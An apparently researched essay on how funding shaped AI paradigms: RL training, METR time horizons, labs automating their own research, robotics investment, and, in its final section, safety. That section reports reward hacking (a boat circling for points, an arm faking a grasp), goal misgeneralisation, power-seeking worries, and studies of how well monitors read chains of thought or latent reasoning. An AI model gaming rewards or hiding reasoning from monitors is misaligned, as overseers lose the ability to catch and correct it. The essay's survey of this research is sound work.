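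Prices per task may rise. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that laboratories will come to prefer a few carefully built tasks to many program-generated ones. If a laboratory spends $1,000 on computing for all the attempts at one task, saving $100 on the task itself is a bad bargain when the model learns much less from it. The argument is sensible, but Mechanize is one of the suppliers on SemiAnalysis's list and would profit if laboratories believed it.

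Researchers used the scores from DARPA's speech tests to see which method was working, then changed their systems themselves. Training in an RL environment changes the model directly, thousands of times a day, so the environment's designer has more influence over the result than the people who wrote DARPA's tests ever had.

### How much of the computing goes to RL

Developers seldom publish RL's share of their computing, and the few published figures vary widely. When Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much computing as pretraining. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the later stages of training its V3.2 model, much of them RL, used a little over 10 per cent as much computing as pretraining.

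The share matters because expanding RL adds little to the total while RL is small. If pretraining takes 100 units and RL takes 1, multiplying RL by ten raises the total only from 101 to 110. Once RL also takes 100, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress on long tasks would probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

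### How long a task models can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the measure in March 2025. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve relating the models' success to the human times. In simplified form, the curve is

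chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A customer might want 80 per cent reliability instead. If b is 1, the model reaches that only on tasks a quarter as long.

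The best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about six hours if the old rate had continued.

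A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, so the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not yet appeared. RL probably explains much of the faster pace, because the timing fits and the gains are greatest where programs can check the work. However, Greenblatt (2025) had thought that much larger RL runs might bring very fast progress that year, but found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

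Other researchers have checked METR's measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Some of the early growth was therefore easier than it looked, but this does not apply to the growth since March 2025, which started from 50 minutes.

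METR's tasks are also unlike most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and precisely specified, and compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

### Customers or the laboratories' own research

AI laboratories also employ programmers and want coding agents for their own work. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In September 2026 the company announced that it had already built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). The heaviest users used as much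 as $23,000 a day, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The median researcher used about eight times as much in a day as a non-coding user of Claude Enterprise spends in a month. This compares one company's costs with another's prices, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

Anthropic has a similar aim. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The filing is partly meant to attract investors, which gives the company good reason to promise rapid improvement. But the laboratories' spending on their own agents suggests that their aim is sincere.

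Some evidence suggests that the plan is working. METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this properly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

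The order of events also suggests that customers did not start the shift. OpenAI released o1 five months before the preview of Claude Code. Laboratories trained models on mathematics problems as early as on code, although hardly anyone pays for solutions to competition mathematics. Both mathematics and code are easy to mark reliably. The main alternative in 2024 was to use the extra computing for more pretraining, and laboratories' own experiments showed that RL was improving scores on hard problems. They would very probably have adopted it even without coding customers.

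GitHub had been selling Copilot since 2022, so the laboratories already knew that programmers would pay for help. Customers then strongly influenced how far RL went. With its early 2025 revenue, Anthropic could not have considered spending $1 billion on RL environments without using investors' money. Its customers can also leave quickly. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to models that users disliked and to a strong competitor from OpenAI. A laboratory that neglected coding would lose income within months and have less to spend on its next model, whatever its researchers preferred.

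### Work that programs cannot easily mark

Customers now want agents for office work as well. Anthropic released one, Claude Cowork, in January 2026 and says in its filing that people adopted it faster than Claude Code at the same stage. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work. OpenAI staff explained at an online event that it applies the abilities of the company's coding agent, Codex, to other programs and files.

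Some of this work is easy to mark. A program can check whether an agent entered the right total in a spreadsheet or updated the right customer's record, but not whether a market report is worth reading. A developer can have another language model mark the report against a checklist, but the training will then reward whatever that model scores highly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR test in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scores from a model that judges arguments poorly are a poor basis for training a model to write them.

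METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. But METR rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Training on checkable tasks may carry over to other work to some extent, or developers may have found better ways to train for judgement.

Results from real workplaces are less impressive than METR's horizons. In November 2026, according to Udinmwen, OpenAI reported that its agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at most, far below 27 hours. Results varied widely even within technical work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2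 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led its index of general ability.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically graded tests favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do. Naam estimates that the tasks AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability are 33 times longer when measured on METR's tasks than in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times longer than at Google. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures from another index of ability. Naam also discusses the objection that staff may give agents tasks that nobody could complete. But such errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference of more than thirtyfold, and OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion.

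An office customer is therefore buying a model whose training favours work that a program can mark. Money from such customers already pays for imitations of more office programs to train models in, but money alone cannot produce a reliable way to mark good judgement. This is one reason why a programmer's employer may spend hundreds of dollars a day on an agent while the average office user spends less than $75 a month.

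## Robotics and the other approaches investors still fund

Robots have the opposite problem to office agents. Anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt, but there is very little recorded experience for it to learn from. Funders have paid for robots since Shakey in the 1960s, and in 2025 and 2026 they paid more than ever. Robotics is therefore a good test of whether money can make up for a paradigm's lack of the data its rivals have.

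### DARPA's driverless-car races

On 13 March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles set off across the desert from Barstow, California. DARPA had promised $1 million to the first team to complete the 142-mile (229-kilometre) course within ten hours. The best vehicle covered 7.5 miles, and no team won the prize. DARPA wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers in dangerous work such as supply convoys. DARPA (2014) explains that the agency chose a prize to reach people beyond its usual contractors. In the 1980s it had paid one contractor to build a driverless vehicle to a fixed plan, then cancelled the project.

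DARPA repeated the race in October 2005, when 195 teams entered and five vehicles completed the 132-mile course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize, finishing in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Stanley used lasers to find safe ground just ahead, learned how that ground appeared on camera, and used the camera to look for similar ground farther away. It kept relearning as the light and the surface changed, whereas the vehicle of the 1980s had trouble with shadows.

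The last race, in 2007, took place in a mock town with other traffic. Six of the 11 teams finished. Carnegie Mellon University's car won in just over four hours, 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's, according to DARPA.

Google then hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon, and began a self-driving project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026, according to the Crunchbase figures in *Market snapshot · April 2026* (2026). DARPA concedes that the effect of its races is hard to quantify. The races clearly trained the people who started the industry, but Google paid for nearly ten years of work before the project sold a ride. Driving also had an advantage over most robotics because car makers had already solved the mechanical problems and a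 company could collect data by having its staff drive around.

### OpenAI's robot hand

In October 2019 OpenAI demonstrated a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program calculated which faces to turn, and a neural network handled the harder part, which was controlling the five fingers to turn them without dropping the cube. The network learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it gained the equivalent of 13,000 years of experience. A thousand real hands running continuously would have needed 13 years to collect as much.

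A simulator never matches a real hand exactly, because rubber fingertips wear and tendons stretch. OpenAI's answer was to train in a great many slightly different simulators. The program picked random values for the size of the cube, the friction of the fingers and many other properties, and training looked for the weights that gave the highest

average reward over all the randomly chosen simulators.

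If the designers estimate the friction at 0.6 but the true value is 0.8, a network trained only at 0.6 may fumble the real cube. A network trained at random values between 0.3 and 1.2 will already have practised close to the true value. The network isn't given the value, so it has to infer it from how the cube moves in the first few seconds. OpenAI's program widened each range whenever the network performed well at the edge of that range.

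The hand succeeded 60 per cent of the time when the cube needed 15 turns and 20 per cent when it needed 26, the hardest case. VentureBeat reported that it could also work with a glove on or with fingers tied together. This was impressive for a network that had never been trained on a real hand, but no factory would buy a machine that fails 40 per cent of the time.

### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

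OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research in October 2020. The public found out the following July, when Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, mentioned it on a podcast, transcribed in Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?* He said AI progressed rapidly wherever data was plentiful, and robotics had too little. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data from its simulators. Speaking loosely, Zaremba said he now thought pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques could follow it. Video might one day do for robots what text had done for GPT-3, but he expected this to need orders of magnitude more computing.

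A spokesperson gave VentureBeat a slightly different reason, saying that training on human feedback had led to faster progress in reinforcement learning. VentureBeat suspected commercial pressure. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI the year before the decision and was licensing GPT-3, while robotics had a poor record even under rich owners. Google had bought Boston Dynamics, one of the most advanced robot makers, and sold it to SoftBank, which agreed to sell control to Hyundai. Honda had retired its Asimo robot after more than a decade.

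Neither Zaremba nor the spokesperson mentioned money. Both represented a company with an important commercial partner, so their silence is little evidence that money played no part. But Zaremba was describing his own decision less than a year after making it, and he called it hard and sad. He still believed in the team's approach and thought OpenAI would have continued if it had been a robotics company. His explanation also fits what OpenAI had just learned from GPT-3. A commercial motive is still a reasonable inference, since the cheaper route to a more capable model was also the one with customers.

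Zaremba advised anyone who did start a robotics company to pick a large market with fairly simple movements, hire many people to operate robots, record a million attempts and train a model to copy them. Several companies have since done much the same. OpenAI formed a new robotics team in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI relaunches robotics unit four years after shutting it down* (2024), and is an investor in Physical Intelligence, one of the best known of these companies.

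### How a robot model turns words into movements

Most of the new companies build vision-language-action models. They start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, so it can recognise a towel and roughly interpret the word "fold". They then train it on recordings of robots at work. The resulting model takes a camera picture and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and outputs the robot's next movement.

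The simplest way to get movements out of a language model is to treat them as words, as Google DeepMind's RT-2 did in 2023. Suppose a gripper can move up to 10 centimetres forwards or backwards in one step. The developer divides that range into 256 intervals, each about 0.8 millimetres wide, and numbers them from 0 to 255. A movement of 2 centimetres forwards falls in interval

256 × (2 + 10) / 20 = 153.6, rounded down to 153.

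The model predicts "153" the same way it predicts the next word of a sentence. It makes similar predictions for the other directions, the angle of the wrist and whether to close the fingers.

In October 2024, Physical Intelligence released π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), a model with a method for producing smoother movement. A second, smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short series of movements. It can send up to 50 movements a second, a rate a robot needs to handle soft things like cloth.

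Developers can therefore reuse the general knowledge in language and vision models that other people paid to pretrain, but they still have to teach the network about weight, grip and timing.

### What robot data costs

Zaremba's million recordings would be affordable. If each lasts a minute, they would take about 16,700 hours to make, and at $30 an hour the operators' wages would come to $500,000. The robots would cost more than that. But a million recordings is a small collection, and if they all come from one type of robot in one laboratory, a model trained on them may fail in a different kitchen.

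A robotics company has to pay for nearly every minute of its data, whereas OpenAI got the text for GPT-3 almost free. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, or very roughly 225 billion words. Typing that many words at 40 words a minute would take 94 million hours, which at $30 an hour would cost about $2.8 billion, not counting the time needed to compose the text.

Simulation is much cheaper than using real robots, but VentureBeat found researchers divided over whether it is enough. The games researcher Julian Togelius argued that real robots are "not a reasonable way to do reinforcement learning", because they are slow and expensive, and they break. Others thought recordings from the real world gave a stronger starting point.

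Another way to save money is to make each recording useful to more than one robot. Physical Intelligence reported in 2026 that its model π0.7 had folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, although it had been trained on folding only with much smaller, hobby-grade arms. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds that the model had used the industrial arms for other tasks. Live in the Future's *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes* reports that the model also cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, after training on only two recordings that involved an air fryer, neither about cooking. These are the company's own demonstrations. If the ability is reliable, it would let companies pool recordings from many machines.

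### Robotics funding and language-model funding

The Californian company Figure announced in September 2025 that investors had committed more than $1 billion to its humanoid robots at a valuation of $39 billion. According to *Robots* (Nayler and Vickery, 2026), Figure had shipped about 150 robots by then, so its valuation was about $260 million per robot shipped.

Other companies have raised similar sums. Skild AI, which makes a general model for robots, raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 at a valuation of over $14 billion (NeuronFeed, *Best AI Robotics Tools*, 2026). NEURA Robotics also raised $1.4 billion in June (AlleyWatch, *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of June 2026*, 2026). In November, the Munich company Agile Robots raised $500 million (Stanciuc, *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*, 2026).

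Physical Intelligence's valuation also rose quickly, from $2.4 billion in November 2024 to $5.6 billion a year later and $11.5 billion in early 2026, according to Sacra's *Physical Intelligence*. By October 2026, the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, although it had no revenue (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

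Estimates of total robotics investment vary because research firms disagree about what counts as robotics. For 2025, PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* gives $27.6 billion, while the investment firm F-Prime gives $22.1 billion. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that F-Prime had counted $50.7 billion for 2026 by the end of September. Crunchbase counted $9.9 billion for the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*.

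OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, 43 per cent of all the money that start-ups raised worldwide (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). The two companies averaged about $36 billion a month, while all of robotics raised less than $6 billion a month by F-Prime's count. Still, robotics attracted roughly fifty times as much in nine months as DARPA's extra spending on Strategic Computing, before adjusting for inflation.

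### What the robots can do

The clearest results come from narrow factory and warehouse jobs. In a trial at BMW, Figure's robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, according to F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026). The figures do not include how often a person had to step in. Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia.

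Agility's investor material assumes that a customer pays about $8,500 a month for each Digit robot and that a worker costs about $30 an hour, according to *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026). A robot that works one eight-hour shift on 22 days a month costs the customer about $48 an hour, more than the worker. With two shifts a day, it costs about $24. The robot saves money only if it works long hours at close to human speed. These figures come from Agility, which sells the robot, and predate its stock market listing.

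General-purpose models do much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5 scored 20.5 per cent on MolmoSpaces, a public test of robot skills. Multiverse Computing reported 30.8 per cent for a version it had shrunk by 60 per cent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Newer models may do better, but these scores are far from what a household would accept. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon now runs a model with 62 billion weights on 500 robots. This is still a small trial, since Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses.

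### Yann LeCun's and David Silver's companies

Some investors are backing researchers who think language models are the wrong foundation for AI. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He argues that text contains too little about the physical world, and wants models that learn from video to predict what will happen next.

Predicting every pixel is hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's method turns each frame into a shorter list of numbers that summarises it, then predicts the next summary. Training reduces

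error = distance between the predicted summary and the actual one.

To control a robot, the model receives a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of many possible movements and picks the movement that should bring the scene closest to that picture.

The best evidence for this comes from LeCun's time at Meta. In 2025 Meta trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using the model could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in new places 65 to 80 per cent of the time. The tasks were simple and the figures are Meta's own, but 62 hours is very little robot data. If the method extends to harder tasks, it would remove much of the obstacle that made Zaremba give up.

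David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Riley lists it among the sixteen companies that raised at least $1 billion each in the second quarter of 2026. Silver and Richard Sutton had set out the idea behind the company in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that human data can't take AI much beyond what people already know, so systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Rewards for those actions could come from measurements in the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks.

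AlphaGo Zero is a strong argument for learning without human examples, but Go came with a perfect simulator and a clear winner. Feedback outside games is often slower and harder to interpret. An exam result, for example, arrives months after the lesson and depends on much besides the teaching. Investors are paying for Silver's record and the possibility that he can make this kind of learning work with such feedback. A billion dollars is enough for a serious attempt, though OpenAI and Anthropic raised that much about every twenty hours in early 2026.

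### China's support for embodied AI

China's government has favoured robots more openly than any other large backer. In 2023 its industry ministry called for mass production of humanoids by 2025 and compared their likely effect to that of computers, smartphones and electric cars. In March 2025 the government named embodied AI, which acts through a physical body, as an industry of the future in its annual work report. That month the state planning agency announced a fund for robotics, AI and other advanced technology, which it expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years. That target covers several industries, so it is a poor guide to how much robot makers will receive.

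These documents present robots as a manufacturing industry that China can lead. Later writers add that China's workforce is shrinking and that American export controls make it harder for China to compete on the largest language models. Both would be sensible reasons to support robotics, but they are the writers' inferences about the government's motives.

China's government is also a customer. Reuters reported in May 2025 that state purchases of humanoids and related technology had risen from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024. Local governments have also helped to set up centres where people guide robots through tasks all day to record training data. This is the most distinctive part of China's policy, because it uses public money to produce data for robots, whereas language models could be trained on text that was already on the web.

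*China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom* (Liao, 2026) reports that investment in Chinese robotics has since passed the American total. HumanoidMegaHub, citing Counterpoint Research, reports that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, with the Chinese maker AGIBOT in the lead. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where a robot can be worth having as an attraction. These sales keep factories busy but are weak evidence that robots can do useful work. China's planning agency warned in November 2025 that the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, many with similar products, and risked a bubble.

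China is pursuing language models as well as robots. AlleyWatch reports that DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in June 2026, and the Financial Times has reported that DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot are now also working on models for robots.

### Whether money can make up for missing data

In 2020 OpenAI was working on both robotics and language models, and it chose language models because they improved faster for the same effort. Language models would very probably have pulled ahead of robotics whoever funded them. A better-funded robotics team could have bought more robot hands and recordings, but today's robot models depend on vision and language models, which were not good enough to build on in 2020. Progress in language models is part of the reason robotics is booming now.

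Investors have a better reason to fund robotics now than they had to fund expert systems in the 1980s, although robotics companies' valuations run far ahead of their results. Adding rules to XCON made it harder to maintain, but training a robot model on more recordings should improve it, and investors can pay for those recordings. Nobody knows how much money this will take, because nobody has published a scaling law for robots as reliable as the one for text. The approaches LeCun and Silver are pursuing might also make most of the recordings unnecessary.

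Waymo is the best precedent for patient funding of robotics. Google could pay for it out of advertising profits, and China's government can support robot makers out of taxes. Physical Intelligence has neither source of money, and it has been raising funds for less than three years.

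## Whether the winning paradigm is the safer one

Microsoft and Google invested in language models because the models were useful or looked likely to be. By settling on this paradigm, funders may have accidentally made AI safer or more dangerous. A safer system here means one that is less likely to pursue an aim its makers did not intend, and that people can more easily catch and correct when it does.

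The losing paradigms' record of very little harm is poor evidence that they are safer. OpenAI Five could only play Dota and XCON could only configure computers, so neither could have done much damage whatever its faults. A fair comparison would need a game-playing agent or a symbolic program as capable as today's language models, and nobody has built one, so researchers must argue from small experiments and from how each kind of system learns.

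### How self-taught agents go wrong

The reward is the only information an RL agent trained from scratch has about what its designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

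The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini collect other examples in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. Another agent, rewarded for human approval, learned to hold its arm between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball.

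Even a correct reward can train an agent to pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, agents learned to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When the researchers moved them to a setting with many keys and few chests, the agents treated collecting keys as a goal in itself. Training had never separated opening chests from collecting keys. This is harmless in a maze, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that a very capable agent might learn to seek power in the same way, because power helps with almost any goal.

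They also point to the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games against a human champion. Commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. A system that chooses such moves is hard to predict, and would be hard to stop if it worked against people.

### The case for language models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents avoid most of these problems. They define a language agent as a language model connected to text files that hold the agent's observations, beliefs, goals and plans. A program passes the relevant sentences to the model, the model writes a plan, and the agent acts on it. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants each start with a written backstory. The program records what happens to each inhabitant and gives the model the important memories when the model plans that inhabitant's next day.

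The designer of such an agent can write "finish the race" instead of inventing a system of points. The model has learned from human writing that people want keys to open things. Anyone who wants to know why the agent did something can read its plan in a file.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini even put a number on the benefit. They start from four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

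- Safe systems of human-level generality are much harder to build than dangerous ones that perform as well: 0.4.
- Some of the dangerous systems meet situations in which they seek power: 0.65.
- They gain so much power that humanity permanently loses control: 0.4.
- This loss is an existential catastrophe: 0.95.

Multiplying the four numbers gives a risk of about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini believe language agents reduce it roughly tenfold, mainly by lowering the first and third numbers. Values of 0.15, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.95, for instance, would give about 1 per cent. But no experiment supports a particular value for any of these numbers, so the tenfold reduction reflects how strongly the two philosophers hold their view and adds no evidence for it.

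*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that language models learned to talk, and absorbed much about what people value, long before they could do much harm. This has given researchers years to question them and study their faults. A self-taught agent, by contrast, might become very good at achieving its goals before it learned any language. The post also notes that developers can train a language model on examples of good behaviour and rely on it to generalise, so nobody has to define good behaviour formally.

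A symbolic system would need that definition, but one reply to the post points out that it would be much easier to analyse than a neural network. This is true of small programs, but XCON's rules became hard to manage once there were thousands of them, and a symbolic program with the breadth of a language model would need far more. Even so, after an accident its programmers could trace which rules had led to the decision, which nobody can do reliably with a neural network's billions of weights.

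### Why imitating people may not be enough

A language agent's text files are readable, but the network that writes them is as opaque as AlphaGo's. A plan in a file helps an overseer only if it reflects what the network is computing.

Next-word prediction does not guarantee a harmless network either. A programmer could describe it as a game in which each token is a move and a correct guess earns a point. To predict the next line of a fraudster's letter, a model has to work out what a fraudster would write. The training method affects which abilities and tendencies a network is likely to develop, but does not rule out dangerous ones.

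In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI released o1, Nadav Brandes accepts that pure language models are fairly safe but objects to training them with reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards correct answers. Brandes argues that a model trained to imitate human writing is under little pressure to surpass human ability or plan far ahead, and that rewarding correct answers creates both pressures. This training also reinforces any chain of thought that leads to a correct answer, whether or not the text honestly represents the model's reasoning. Brandes does not object to the milder RL that made ChatGPT helpful, because it added little to what the model could do.

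A commenter replied that written reasoning is an improvement because it moves part of the work out of the network and into text. Between two equally capable systems, the commenter would prefer a weaker model that reasons at length in words to a stronger one that does everything internally. Brandes answered that nobody should take the level of capability as given, because the first priority is to stay below a dangerous one. Brandes is right about what a cautious society would do, but the commenter's comparison has proved more useful in practice because no leading laboratory stopped at pure language models. Another commenter had put the chance that they would stop there at about zero, arguing that people want a system that does their work, "not one that just tells them what to do".

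Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects language models to be overtaken by a more dangerous paradigm that relies much more on RL. He doubts that friendly language models will work out how to make the next paradigm safe, as some people hope, because plenty of capable humans could already be working on the safety of RL agents and hardly any are. He guesses that about a thousand times as much money and effort goes into making these agents more powerful as into making them safe. His forecast could be wrong, since language models have outlasted many predictions that they would stall, but David Silver's well-funded company is already working on a paradigm of this kind.

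### How well a monitor can read the reasoning

Brandes's objection is partly testable. If RL makes written reasoning misleading, a monitor that reads it should become worse at detecting misbehaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. A common score for it is

share of misbehaving cases it catches × share of innocent cases it clears.

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the misbehaviour and clears 90 per cent of the innocent cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it clears none of the innocent cases.

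OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) has the largest set of tests, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the route the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

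Monitoring the chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only actions and answers in almost every setting. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked two of its large RL training runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This counts against Brandes's prediction, although OpenAI warns that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

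Model size also affected monitorability. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computing varied a hundredfold, then gave them all the same RL tasks. At equal ability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. This supports the commenter who preferred weaker models that think in words. OpenAI calls the extra computing that the smaller model needs a "monitorability tax". The amount is uncertain because OpenAI trained each size only once. A customer who just wants working code has little reason to pay for the extra computing.

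*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* is less reassuring. It found that three of 14 models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a clear answer. Larger models with the same kind of training tended to be harder to read, and so did reasoning about harder questions. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53 per cent. The garbled passages therefore seem to help the models reach correct answers, although the cut also left the models less room to reason. Claude models were notably more legible, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter as well as RL itself.

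In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested one such choice by training two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights, by RL on different kinds of checkable tasks. Instruction-following tasks require the model to obey stated constraints, such as a word limit. The table shows how much the monitor's score improved, averaged over both models.

| Training tasks | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
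|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column somewhat overstates the results, because it takes the best point in the first 300 steps. Even so, the type of task clearly made a difference. Adding a stage of instruction-following training after the other tasks raised the 4-billion-weight model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor. A laboratory that trained only on the code its customers pay for would miss part of the available gain.

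Xiong and colleagues also investigated why some models were more monitorable. Those models gave less varied responses and drew more on the user's prompt, but their answers did not depend more strongly on the written reasoning. The reasoning had become more useful to the monitor without clearly becoming a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

### If the reasoning stops being text

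Developers also have a financial reason to give up written reasoning. Latent reasoning, which a model does in its internal numbers, needs far fewer steps and so costs less to run. The case for restricting these designs depends partly on whether people could still monitor such a model.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared the two kinds of reasoning by giving a model a question twice, once with an added sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer. If the model switched to the suggested answer, it had relied on this hint. The monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on it.

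One monitor read the written reasoning. A similar monitor for latent reasoning read a rough translation of the internal numbers into words. The third, a probe, was a small program trained directly on the model's internal numbers. The scores below come from datasets that the monitors had not trained on. Each score is the chance that the monitor rates a random case of reliance as more suspicious than a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

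| Type of reasoning | Monitor | Mathematics | Social common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Reads text | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Written | Probe | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Latent, first method | Reads translation | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Latent, first method | Probe | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Latent, second method | Reads translation | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Latent, second method | Probe | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The subject of the question mattered more than the form of reasoning. In mathematics, models wrote working that contradicted their own answers in 79 per cent of cases where they relied on the hint and 4 per cent of cases where they did not. On common-sense questions, a model can write plausible support for almost any answer, so reliance on the hint is harder to detect from the text.

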